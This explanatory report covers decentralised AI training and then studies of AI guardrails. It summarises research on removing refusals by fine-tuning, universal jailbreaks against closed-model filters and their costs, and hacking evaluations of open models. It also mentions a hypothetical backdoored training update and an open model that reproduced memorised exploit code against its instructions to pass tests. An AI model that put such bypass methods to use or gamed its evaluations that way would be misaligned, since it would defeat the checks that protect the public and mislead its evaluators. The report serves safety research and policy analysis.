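Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 that training Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, about a thousand times Covenant-72B's total. Grok 4 is no longer a current model, and frontier labs rarely publish such figures. Epoch AI also found that the largest training runs had been growing about fivefold a year. If that growth has continued, the largest run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ calculations, roughly ten thousand times Covenant-72B's total.

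The difference is smaller when a decentralised network is compared with a single data centre. In December 2025 the largest active network Epoch AI could find was Templar, which was training Covenant-72B. It performed about 9 × 10¹⁷ useful calculations a second. Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Atlanta could reach about 3 × 10²⁰, about 300 times as many.

Decentralised runs have also grown faster, by about twentyfold a year since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that they would catch up in five and a half years if both trends held. For a gap of G, the time needed is

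years = log G ÷ log (decentralised growth ÷ frontier growth)

so the gap never closes unless decentralised runs grow faster than frontier runs. Starting from a thousandfold gap, the yearly growth that decentralised runs would need is as follows.

| Growth of frontier runs | To catch up in 3 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold a year | 50-fold | 20-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.5-fold a year | 25-fold | 10-fold | 5-fold |
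| None | 10-fold | 4-fold | 2-fold |

A ten-thousandfold gap would raise the five-year figures by about 60%. The bottom row is relevant to proposals to halt frontier training. If a halt applied only to large sites, decentralised runs that kept growing twentyfold a year would catch up in a little over two years.

These runs probably cannot keep growing that fast. Epoch AI estimated that the largest runs of 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ calculations, and neither Covenant-72B nor Pluralis-8B used more. Staying on the trend would have required completing a run of about 10²⁵ calculations by the end of 2026.

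Epoch AI used older projects to estimate an upper limit on the size of decentralised training runs. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, could at its peak have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations in 100 days, roughly enough to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network's equipment is worth about $30 billion, which would buy an AI data centre capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ calculations. Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger but probably won't reach the frontier this decade.

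INTELLECT-1's developers also cite Bitcoin and argue that the right payments could attract more computing power than any single data centre has. But Bitcoin can pay strangers automatically because anyone can check a miner's work almost instantly, and a contribution to training is much harder to check.

A network might matter without reaching the frontier. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 with far less compute, using only about twelve times as much as Covenant-72B. A network on the scale of Folding@home could exceed that. To match Kimi K2.5, it would also need Moonshot's methods, its data and the many experiments behind them. INTELLECT-1 shows how much those can matter. It would score about 98 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 148 for Kimi K2.5.

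### Shared ownership, or another tool for large owners

Large companies can use the same methods. *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025), a survey of the field, distinguishes decentralisation by a community, as with INTELLECT-1, from decentralisation within an organisation, as with Meta's Llama 3. Google DeepMind and Meta have done significant research on these techniques.

Companies spread training across sites mainly to get enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that supplying five gigawatts in one place is harder than spreading the demand over several counties or states. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* sketches a ten-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects companies to build multi-gigawatt sites first. A company can link its sites with dedicated fibre,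 so it loses less efficiency than a volunteer network. Any improvement in low-communication training could therefore help the largest owners of computing power at least as much as the smallest.

Donated hardware has so far made possible a larger open training run than any network of pooled hardware has managed, though a donor can decline to give again. In September 2026 the research organisation Open Athena began training a 535-billion-parameter model called Marin on chips donated by a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori (Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026)). Only 23 billion parameters are active for any one token, so training on the planned 18 trillion tokens will take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ calculations, five times Covenant-72B's total. The project publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes.

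Pluralis wants contributors to future networks to own a model jointly, charge for its use and share the income, with no single participant holding all the weights. The owners could run the model behind filters and monitor it for misuse, but outside researchers would not have the free access to weights that many advocates of openness want.

Pluralis-8B did not yet work that way. Avraham and colleagues write that no single party ever possesses the full weights, but Pluralis ran the first and last stages alone and kept four machines in each of the others. Its machines therefore held every stage, so the company could presumably have assembled the full model. The first and last stages also accounted for about 30% of the run's computing power. The authors acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" and needed Pluralis's own nodes, and they describe a network with no central coordination as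 a goal.

For now, the evidence better fits the more modest reading. People without a large data centre have jointly trained models that would have been respectable in 2023, but a company organised the work each time. Covenant-72B also shows that taking part can be expensive, since few individuals own a machine with eight B200s.

### Checking strangers' work and deciding who may join

Participants in an open network may be careless, cheat to collect a reward or want to sabotage the model. For reinforcement learning, Prime Intellect's TOPLOC system requires each volunteer's machine to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with every answer. A trusted validator then runs the answer through the model and compares the fingerprints. This can be up to a hundred times faster than generating the answer, because the model can process a finished text all at once. The validator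 needs to check only a random sample, since volunteers don't know which answers will be checked and are removed from the network if caught cheating.

Pre-training needs a different test, because participants send updates rather than text. In Covenant-72B, a validator applied a participant's update to the model and checked whether the model then predicted a small sample of text better. If the update improved predictions more on random text than on the text assigned to that participant, it received a negative score, because the participant had probably copied someone else's work. The system also scaled the updates so that one abnormally large update couldn't dominate the average.

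These tests catch laziness and crude sabotage better than subtle sabotage. A participant could in principle send an update that improves predictions on ordinary text while also teaching the model to misbehave when a particular phrase appears in its input. A test of average performance could easily miss that. Neither test helps control how people use the model afterwards.

Someone also has to run the tests and decide who may join, even in Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B, which their developers call "permissionless" because anyone who meets the requirements can apply. Pluralis used a single service, the Authorizer, which checked each machine's hardware, connection and software, assigned the machine to a stage and issued it a renewable pass. The company could remove a participant by refusing to renew the pass. It allowed about 60 outside machines at a time and admitted 208 of 612 applicants, counted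 by internet address, refusing most of the others for lack of room. In Covenant-72B, about 24 participants submitted updates in an average round, and the validator used updates from about 17 of them.

A network has good reason to use a gatekeeper, since one bad machine can slow or damage everyone's work. But an organisation that can exclude participants and choose whose updates count holds much of the power that decentralisation is meant to spread. A network could elect its gatekeeper or divide the role, though it would then respond more slowly to an attack.

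### Rules that count chips

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) warns that governments could have less control over AI development if large companies train models across several sites or communities train them over the internet. Governments have the most control when a few organisations train models at large sites that are easy to detect.

Multi-site training by one company is the easier of the two to regulate. A rule applied to each site separately would miss a run divided among twelve sites, but a government could count all the chips a company controls. The sites would still be large, and the government could identify and locate their owner.

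Community training is harder, because the participants may be small, numerous and in different countries. A run the size of Kimi K2.5's needs about 1,900 chips, which could be split among fifty sites with fewer than 40 chips each. Nobody has shown that a trillion-parameter model can be trained that way, but if it can, inspectors who visit only large data centres would miss it.

The networks of 2024 to 2026 would have been easy to find. They published live dashboards or recorded contributions on a public blockchain, and each had a company behind it. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged all their updates through storage run by one American company, Cloudflare. A regulator could have put duties on the organiser, the gatekeeper or the storage provider without counting chips. But Prime Intellect and Pluralis both plan to remove central coordination from their systems, and a group that wanted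 to hide would have no reason to publish a dashboard.

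## Experiments on guardrails in open and closed models

Limits on chips affect who can train a model, while guardrails are meant to limit what people do with it afterwards. Each side in the dispute calls the other's guardrails brittle, which can mean that they are easy to defeat or that they misjudge legitimate use, for example by refusing to answer a virologist's ordinary question. Experiments can measure both problems. Testers express ease of defeat as the hours, money or further training an attacker needs. Reducing one problem often makes the other worse, because a filter that blocks more attackers usually blocks more legitimate users too.

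### Why trained refusals are shallow

Developers teach a model to refuse after it has learned nearly everything it knows. In 2023 Jain and colleagues found that this late training mostly adds a thin "wrapper" that hides a model's underlying abilities and rarely changes the abilities themselves. A little more training can bring them back. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, use this finding to explain why guardrails added late in training have held up badly in open-weight models. Also in 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could suppress refusals, and that harmless fine-tuning could weaken them too.

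The early experiments used different models, attacks and scores, so their results were hard to compare. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Two of the nine were harmless fine-tuning. They tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack, as a determined attacker might, and graded answers to harmful requests from 0 (a refusal) to 1 (a full, specific and convincing answer). They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on a general-knowledge exam, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal.

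Every model failed this test. The most effective attack on each one raised its score above 0.74, and ordinary models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Larger models did no better in a few preliminary trials. One attack raised the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 to 0.93 and the 8-billion version to 0.83. The scores measure how readily a model complies and how convincing its answers are, but they don't measure whether its instructions would work, and models this small probably contain little dangerous knowledge.

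People also strip refusals from open models outside the laboratory. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss stripped in this way have appeared since its release. A company can also weaken the refusals by accident when it adapts an open model to its own documents. EleutherAI, itself an open developer, concedes in *Deep Ignorance*, a summary of the research it led, that guardrails borrowed from closed models are "trivial to bypass via finetuning, even accidentally".

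Closed developers face part of this problem when they sell fine-tuning as a service. They can screen customers' training data, but Hossain and colleagues cite several attacks that got past such screening.

### Training models to resist tampering

Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make refusals harder to remove. The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands of harmful examples or more. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred steps, each of which is one small adjustment to the weights. Even a defence that lasted thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to defeat.

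Hossain and colleagues tested seven of these defences on three models. Two cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to between 7% and 9%, roughly what guessing would give, and attackers still reached average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Four others barely changed the outcome on most of the models. The seventh, TAR, lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. A version of Llama that TAR's inventors published did somewhat better against the worst attack, but its exam score was 18% instead of about 45%, partly because it often ignored the required answer format.

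The defences did better against a deliberately weakened attack. After some tuning, one called Booster cut the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on a Qwen model, though only to 0.41 on a Llama model. Defences like this might therefore be worth adding to protect against accidents and attackers who make little effort, but they are a poor reason to publish a model that would be dangerous without its refusals.

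Casper co-wrote both these papers and *Deep Ignorance*, so the three are less independent than they look. But the experiments mostly use published models, and Hossain and colleagues released their testing software, so a sceptic can repeat much of the work.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If refusals only hide what a model knows, a more durable guardrail would prevent it from learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with the full collection of text and others with documents related to biological weapons filtered out. The strictest filter removed every document flagged by a list of keywords, 8 to 9% of the total. A milder filter used a small language model to recheck the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restore the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing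 power as training.

The researchers measured the effect with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology, a harmless proxy for dangerous knowledge. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46% on the standard set, compared with the 25% expected by chance, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a second test that didn't show the model the options side by side, and the filtered models scored at about chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

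They then tried to teach the models the missing material by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best earlier defences. The attack still took only 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $100 at a rental price of $3 per chip-hour.

O'Brien and colleagues think attackers would find it harder to obtain the text than the chips. The text they used for the attack is part of a set of research materials that cost more than $200,000 to make, and a truly dangerous collection might be even harder to assemble. This is a plausible obstacle for a novice. An expert could overcome it more easily, but would also need the model's help less.

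Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. When the researchers supplied a relevant scientific abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding a method called circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, largely prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when attackers both supplied the abstract and fine-tuned the model. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves. Casper and colleagues reply that human experts find and use such material better than novices, and that the same may be true of models with knowledge of the field. Casper and colleagues know of no test of this in large models.

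Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour. Two other groups removed toxic and harmful text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs particular documents to learn precise scientific facts but can pick up a tendency to be rude or obliging from almost any text. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked best when it covers a whole scientific field and less well for narrow topics, and that one attempt to filter gpt-oss's training data was ineffective. Moonshot cut hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data, but the model kept most of its hacking ability, which fits this pattern.

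The result may also not hold for a much larger model, which might work out missing facts from harmless text. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were weaker than other open models of their size, and the researchers tested them on questions, not laboratory work. The team also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, but found no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

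Filtering training data also hinders legitimate users. A model that knows little virology is less useful to a vaccine researcher as well as to a terrorist, and the researcher can't unlock the missing knowledge by proving their identity. Either of them can give the model the relevant papers, though.

### Knowledge in removable compartments

A developer could avoid this problem by training two versions of a model, one with the sensitive knowledge for vetted users and one without it for everyone else, but training a frontier model twice is extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method called GRAM that produces both versions from a single training run. Researchers at AE Studio, a software company, developed it with Anthropic.

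For each sensitive subject, GRAM adds a small group of artificial neurons to every layer of the model. During training on virology text, for example, it updates the virology neurons more often than the rest of the model, and sometimes freezes the rest entirely. Most of the virology knowledge therefore collects in those neurons, and deleting them removes much of it.

The researchers tested this on an 800-million-parameter model with compartments for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. They measured its knowledge by how much training an ordinary model needed to predict the same text equally well. One GRAM model, with different compartments deleted each time, performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered text. Malicious fine-tuning recovered little of the deleted knowledge. But, as the wrapper explanation predicts, it recovered nearly all the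 knowledge that a conventional "unlearning" method had supposedly removed from a finished model.

GRAM also worked better than filtering when half of the training text had no subject labels, as is likely in practice, because unlabelled text about a sensitive subject still tended to train the right compartment. In tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a compartment left larger models further behind an unrestricted model of the same size. But the larger models still had more knowledge of the removed subject in absolute terms.

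In its July statement, Anthropic mentioned this research as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A developer could publish a model without its sensitive compartments and offer the complete version to vetted users on its own servers. That would address the fear of misuse better than the fear of concentrated power, because the developer would still decide who could use the most sensitive abilities.

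No one has shown that GRAM works at close to frontier size. Kimi K3 has about 600 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiment, and the researchers haven't yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic hasn't used the method in its products and isn't sure it ever will.

### Attacks on closed models' filters

Closed developers also train their models to refuse, but filters around the model give much more protection. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic study, replayed a sample of attackers' prompts against versions of Claude with different defences. About 16% succeeded against a version with no safety training, presumably because many of the prompts were poor attacks. Refusal training lowered the success rate only to 14%. A filter on incoming requests cut it to 2%, and a second filter on the answers cut it to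 0.5%.

Attackers adapt, so tests with a fixed set of prompts understate what they can do. Anthropic therefore also paid people to search for a universal jailbreak, one method that works on most or all harmful requests in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers found four that defeated the older filters on all eight target questions, after an average of 27 hours of work each. They found only one such method against a newer filter that reads each answer together with the request, and it took 100 hours. In more than 1,700 hours of combined effort, testers found none that fully defeated the final system. However, experts outside the paid programme, using automated tools and considerable effort, did find universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version that the paid testers had failed to break.

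Jailbreaks can also make a model less capable. Two methods that worked against the older filters reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science exam from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Attackers may therefore not get the model's full ability, though a better method may reduce it less.

The British government's AI Security Institute has run the most extensive outside tests. By December 2025, when its *Frontier AI Trends Report* came out, it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The jailbroken systems gave answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no guardrails. But for requests about biological weapons, the time experts needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to more than seven hours between two leading models released six months apart.

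How well a model's guardrails hold depends heavily on which requests its developer chooses to defend against. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies described one model that took his team about five hours to break on biology and 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. Different developers' latest models took between 30 minutes and five hours. The institute found almost no relationship between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack, which suggests that models won't become more resistant just by becoming more capable, and that developers have to invest in guardrails.

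Attackers have continued to get past safeguards since then. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that finds universal jailbreaks for the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that Davies's team had broken through the hacking safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

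FAR.AI, an American research non-profit, estimated how much it would cost an attacker to get past the guardrails of four closed models. It ran several hundred thousand prompts, built from known types of attack, against the models under the same conditions. It counted an attack as universal if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that finding a universal attack for xAI's Grok 4.5 would cost $58, or $24 for hacking alone. The accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), puts the cost for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $278. FAR.AI found no universal attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would probably cost more than $14,000.

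Neither model was secure against every attack. A jailbreak of Fable 5 led to American export controls in 2026. The security vendor Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk* reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the British institute found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI says it then blocked the attacks the institute had reported. FAR.AI's $14,000 is therefore best read as the price of breaking these models with known techniques, and a skilled attacker who invents a new one might pay less.

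### What filters cost legitimate users

According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic ran its final system silently on real traffic and found that it would have refused 0.05% of that traffic, compared with 0.38% for the earlier system. The first study also gives a false-positive rate of 1.74% for one version on Claude's website, so the two papers' figures may not measure the same thing. The new system also needs far less computing power than the old one, which added 23% to the computation required.

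Even a filter that stops only 0.05% of exchanges can affect many innocent people, because real attempts are rare. Suppose a service handles 100 million exchanges a day and one in a million is a serious attempt to build a weapon. The filter would stop 50,000 exchanges a day, and at most 100 of those would be real attempts, so at least 99.8% of the refusals would be mistakes. A developer might reasonably accept that to prevent a catastrophe, but most of the mistaken refusals would affect biologists and chemists.

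Fable 5's filters may have intervened more often, since Anthropic reported only that they did so in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.05% of traffic in the experiment, because a session can contain many requests and Fable 5's filters covered more subjects. Anthropic later loosened the biology filter, which suggests that it had been stopping a lot of legitimate work.

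### Open and closed models on both measures

Tests of models as released can miss most of the difference between open and closed guardrails. The cloud company Ubicloud found that two open-weight models, Kimi and Nemotron, scored within 1.4 points of Claude on standard safety tests. But such tests don't cover someone who changes the weights, and they are a poor measure of how well a model resists a persistent attacker. Cisco's *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) tested eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single prompts.

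| Guardrail | Ease of defeat | Misjudgement of legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights with trained refusals | Hossain and colleagues defeated them in all 21 models; minutes and tens of dollars may be enough | The owner can remove a refusal that gets in the way |
| Open weights with filtered training data | Withstood about $100 worth of further training; fails if the user supplies the information | Withholds the knowledge from everyone, though users can supply it |
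| Closed model with weak filters | $58 to $278, or 10 to 30 minutes of expert time | No comparable measurement |
| Closed model with the strongest filters | More than $14,000 with known attacks; about five to seven hours of expert time for biology in 2025 | 0.05% of traffic in Anthropic's experiment; fewer than 5% of sessions on Fable 5 |

The guardrails of the best-defended closed models are clearly harder to defeat than those of open models, but the guardrails of the worst-defended closed models are not. The British institute similarly found that the guardrails of open-weight models were defeated about as quickly as those of poorly defended closed ones. Keeping the weights private gives developers the chance to build strong guardrails, but some have made little use of it.

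Open models have an advantage for legitimate use because their owners can correct overly strict guardrails. Hugging Face benefited from this when closed models refused to help it investigate a break-in. None of these studies measured how often open and closed models wrongly refuse the same legitimate requests, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

FAR.AI argues that an attacker who fails with one model will try others, so safety depends on the model with the weakest safeguards within reach. Strong filters on a leading closed model therefore protect the public mainly against abilities that no poorly guarded model has yet. The British institute calls the time before such a model catches up an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can prepare. Open models are about four months behind on average, so the buffer may be short.

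### Research that needed the weights

Supporters of open models reply that outsiders can't study guardrails properly without the weights. Some of the most useful results support them. The inventors of tamper-resistant training had overstated how well it worked, and other researchers could show this only because they could retrain the models themselves. Hossain and colleagues needed the weights of all 21 models. O'Brien and colleagues used an open-weight model, Llama 3.3, to write their list of keywords and fine-tuned another to sort the suspect documents. They then published their own models so that others could study the internals of a network that lacks knowledge of a subject.

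Closed developers also benefit from access to a model's internal activity. Anthropic's final filter system needs little computing power partly because it reads Claude's internal activity as the model writes, which an outsider using the API can't do. Researchers who don't have their own frontier model can develop similar methods on open models. Casper and colleagues say that the release of DeepSeek's R1 made independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.

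Most of these experiments, however, used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, far below the frontier. Outsiders, including FAR.AI and the British institute, also found many of the faults in closed models without access to the weights. Publishing frontier weights would most help research on questions that depend on model size, such as whether filtering still works in a model with a trillion parameters.

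## Tests of what open models can do in hacking and biology

Removing a model's guardrails is dangerous only if the model can then help people do harm they couldn't easily do without it. Evaluators look for such abilities with capability tests, which Zhang sorts into automated assessments, expert red-teaming, and uplift trials. In an uplift trial, some people attempt a task with the model's help and others without it. Only this method directly measures how much the model helps people.

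Capability tests don't measure harm. A real attacker also has to want to do damage, choose a target and avoid detection, so a model can do well on a test without making attacks more common. A poor result is also only weak evidence that a model is safe. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests "can show that an AI system is dangerous" but "cannot show that it is safe".

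### The main hacking test

Many of the published hacking results come from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark that uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American government's AI testing body, describes the procedure in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). For each flaw, the model receives a version of V8 that contains the flaw, along with the patch that fixed it, and tries to write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. Software then runs the exploit and checks for 16 capabilities. The lowest involve reaching the faulty code and making V8 crash. The highest is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program.

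Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that test settings can make a model's score misleadingly low. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had launched in August, at first averaged 0.61 points out of 16 on exploit-writing tasks, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, scored 2.80. The institute's staff read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking in 32 of the 41 tasks. After they changed three settings that affected how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, its average rose to 8.34, against 3.37 for GLM-5.2 under the same settings. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the institute had concluded on 2 October, four weeks before the new results came out, that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent.

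High scores should also be read with care. The institute pointed out that the test runs V8 alone, without Chrome's sandbox, which confines an attacker who has taken over one part of the browser. The flaws are also public, so a model may have seen descriptions of them, or even working exploits, during training.

The security company Irregular found signs of such memorisation when it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that researchers had planted in open-source programs. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. The model kept reproducing memorised code even when the instructions forbade it. Irregular has also seen closed models rely on memory, so memorisation probably inflates the scores of both open and closed models. This reliance on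 memory matters less for an attacker who wants to exploit a known flaw than for one looking for a new one.

### Three open models in three months

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, dated 8 July 2026, found that the model was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out in June. It performed similarly to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Some closed models were well ahead. On CTF-Archive, a set of 285 difficult security puzzles, GLM-5.2 solved 39%, compared with 66% for Claude Mythos Preview and 71% for GPT-5.5.

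Two weeks later, CAISI and the British government's AI Security Institute published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study of Moonshot's model. Kimi K3 did somewhat better than GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench but never achieved arbitrary code execution. The leading American models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks, The Decoder reported. Kimi K3 got about halfway through a simulated attack on a company network, according to The Decoder, though it finished the attack in at least one attempt. TechInformed cautions that the network had a deliberately built route through it and nobody defending it.

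GLM-5.3 was a much larger step. In an assessment on 17 September, CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date" but put it about four months behind the best American models. On 29 September, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared the model with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced in April but given only to selected defenders because it judged it too dangerous for general release. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference is small enough to be chance.

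The evaluators counted success on ExploitBench in different ways, so the scores in this table are comparable within a row but not reliably between rows.

| Evaluator and date | What counts | Open model | Closed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, July | Share of all capabilities | GLM-5.2: 21.4% | Mythos Preview: 57.2% |
| UK AISI and CAISI, July | Share of all capabilities | Kimi K3: 32.2% | Leading American models: 76.2% on average |
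| CAISI, September, as Vonk reports | Share of all capabilities, best of three attempts | GLM-5.3: 61.1% | Best American model: 100% |
| Anthropic, September, as Vonk reports | Complete exploits only, every attempt | GLM-5.3: 12% | Mythos Preview: 14% |
| Japan's institute, October, as 日本時事新聞 reports | Share of all capabilities, one attempt | GLM-5.3: 52.1% | Claude Opus 4.8: 32.6% |

CAISI's verdict is compatible with Anthropic's. It sounds much milder because CAISI compared GLM-5.3 with the best model available in September, while Anthropic compared it with Mythos Preview, which had caused so much alarm in April. Mythos Preview was four months old when Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, so a model that roughly matches it is about four months behind.

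All the evaluators have their own interests. Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk, who usually argues for running models on one's own hardware, notes that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could be both sincere and commercially convenient. CAISI is part of the US government, which sees itself in a race with China. Z.ai gains customers from high scores, but its own figure for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, about 8.7 out of 16, lies between the Japanese and American results. Z.ai, Anthropic and the two governments got similar results, so commercial bias is unlikely to explain them.

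Z.ai's other headline figure deserves more caution because it comes from CyberGym, a benchmark that tests models on known vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and beat Anthropic's Fable 5, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but the score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 is better than Fable 5 at finding new vulnerabilities or attacking a network.

### Closer to real attacks

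A complete attack usually involves many steps, and a model that can write an exploit may still fail partway through. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 thirteen scenarios based on real incidents, in which the model had to break into a simulated network, move between machines and extract data. It completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a different test, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Open models have nevertheless improved quickly. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the earlier GLM-5.2 often managed the early stages of an attack but solved none of the challenges in that report's test suite.

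An Anthropic researcher also worked with GLM-5.3 for a day. Vonk reports that the model needed less than an hour of the researcher's attention to find several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combine them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 against current releases of real browsers. When Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, fixes a security flaw, it publishes the change in its source code before the update reaches users. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how GLM-5.3 used those changes to find the flaws in the version people were still running. It compromised all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 each, and its fastest attempt took 12 hours. Z.ai had launched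 the model in August, so the model almost certainly couldn't have memorised these fixes.

These attacks took place offline and harmed nobody, but they are the strongest evidence here that an open model can threaten ordinary users. Success depended heavily on the target. GLM-5.3 failed to compromise Chrome, although Epoch AI spent about $100,000 on computing trying. The attacks on recent Firefox versions also needed an unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. The fix should make similar attacks harder.

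### The lag in hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the first public analysis of the question by Britain's AISI, puts the leading open models four to seven months behind the frontier. Most open models from 2025 had trailed by six to ten months.

The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. The tasks ranged from ones a data analyst could do to ones for specialists with over ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from simulated networks. The one the institute describes in detail has about 20 machines and 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute considers this weaker evidence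 because it has fewer networks than tasks, and because a model may stall from a lack of hacking skill or of persistence.

The institute warned that these results couldn't predict whether open models would soon reproduce the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. GLM-5.3 largely did so within four months, at least at writing exploits. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a wider index of hacking tests and puts GLM-5.3 further behind. Open models seem closest to closed ones at writing exploits for known flaws.

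### What each release added

The main test scores don't directly show how much risk an open release adds, because CAISI switched off the closed models' filters to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account can't use Mythos Preview or an unfiltered GPT-5.5, so the best closed-model score is the wrong baseline for what that person could already do with AI.

The release of GLM-5.2 added little raw ability and mainly made existing abilities cheaper and easier to obtain. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which anyone could pay to use, scored nearly twice as high on ExploitBench with their outer filters off. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that had no stated criminal purpose. On tasks that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 could both solve every time, GLM-5.2 cost the British institute $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17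 for Opus 4.6.

GLM-5.3 also did better than earlier options in the Japanese test, reaching the highest level on eight of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 reached it on none and Opus 4.8 on one. The strongest closed models could do more, but their public versions had filters. British testers had defeated the hacking filters on leading closed models within hours, so a skilled attacker could probably have got similar help before August, at the risk of being noticed and banned. The release most helped people who had neither that skill nor approved access.

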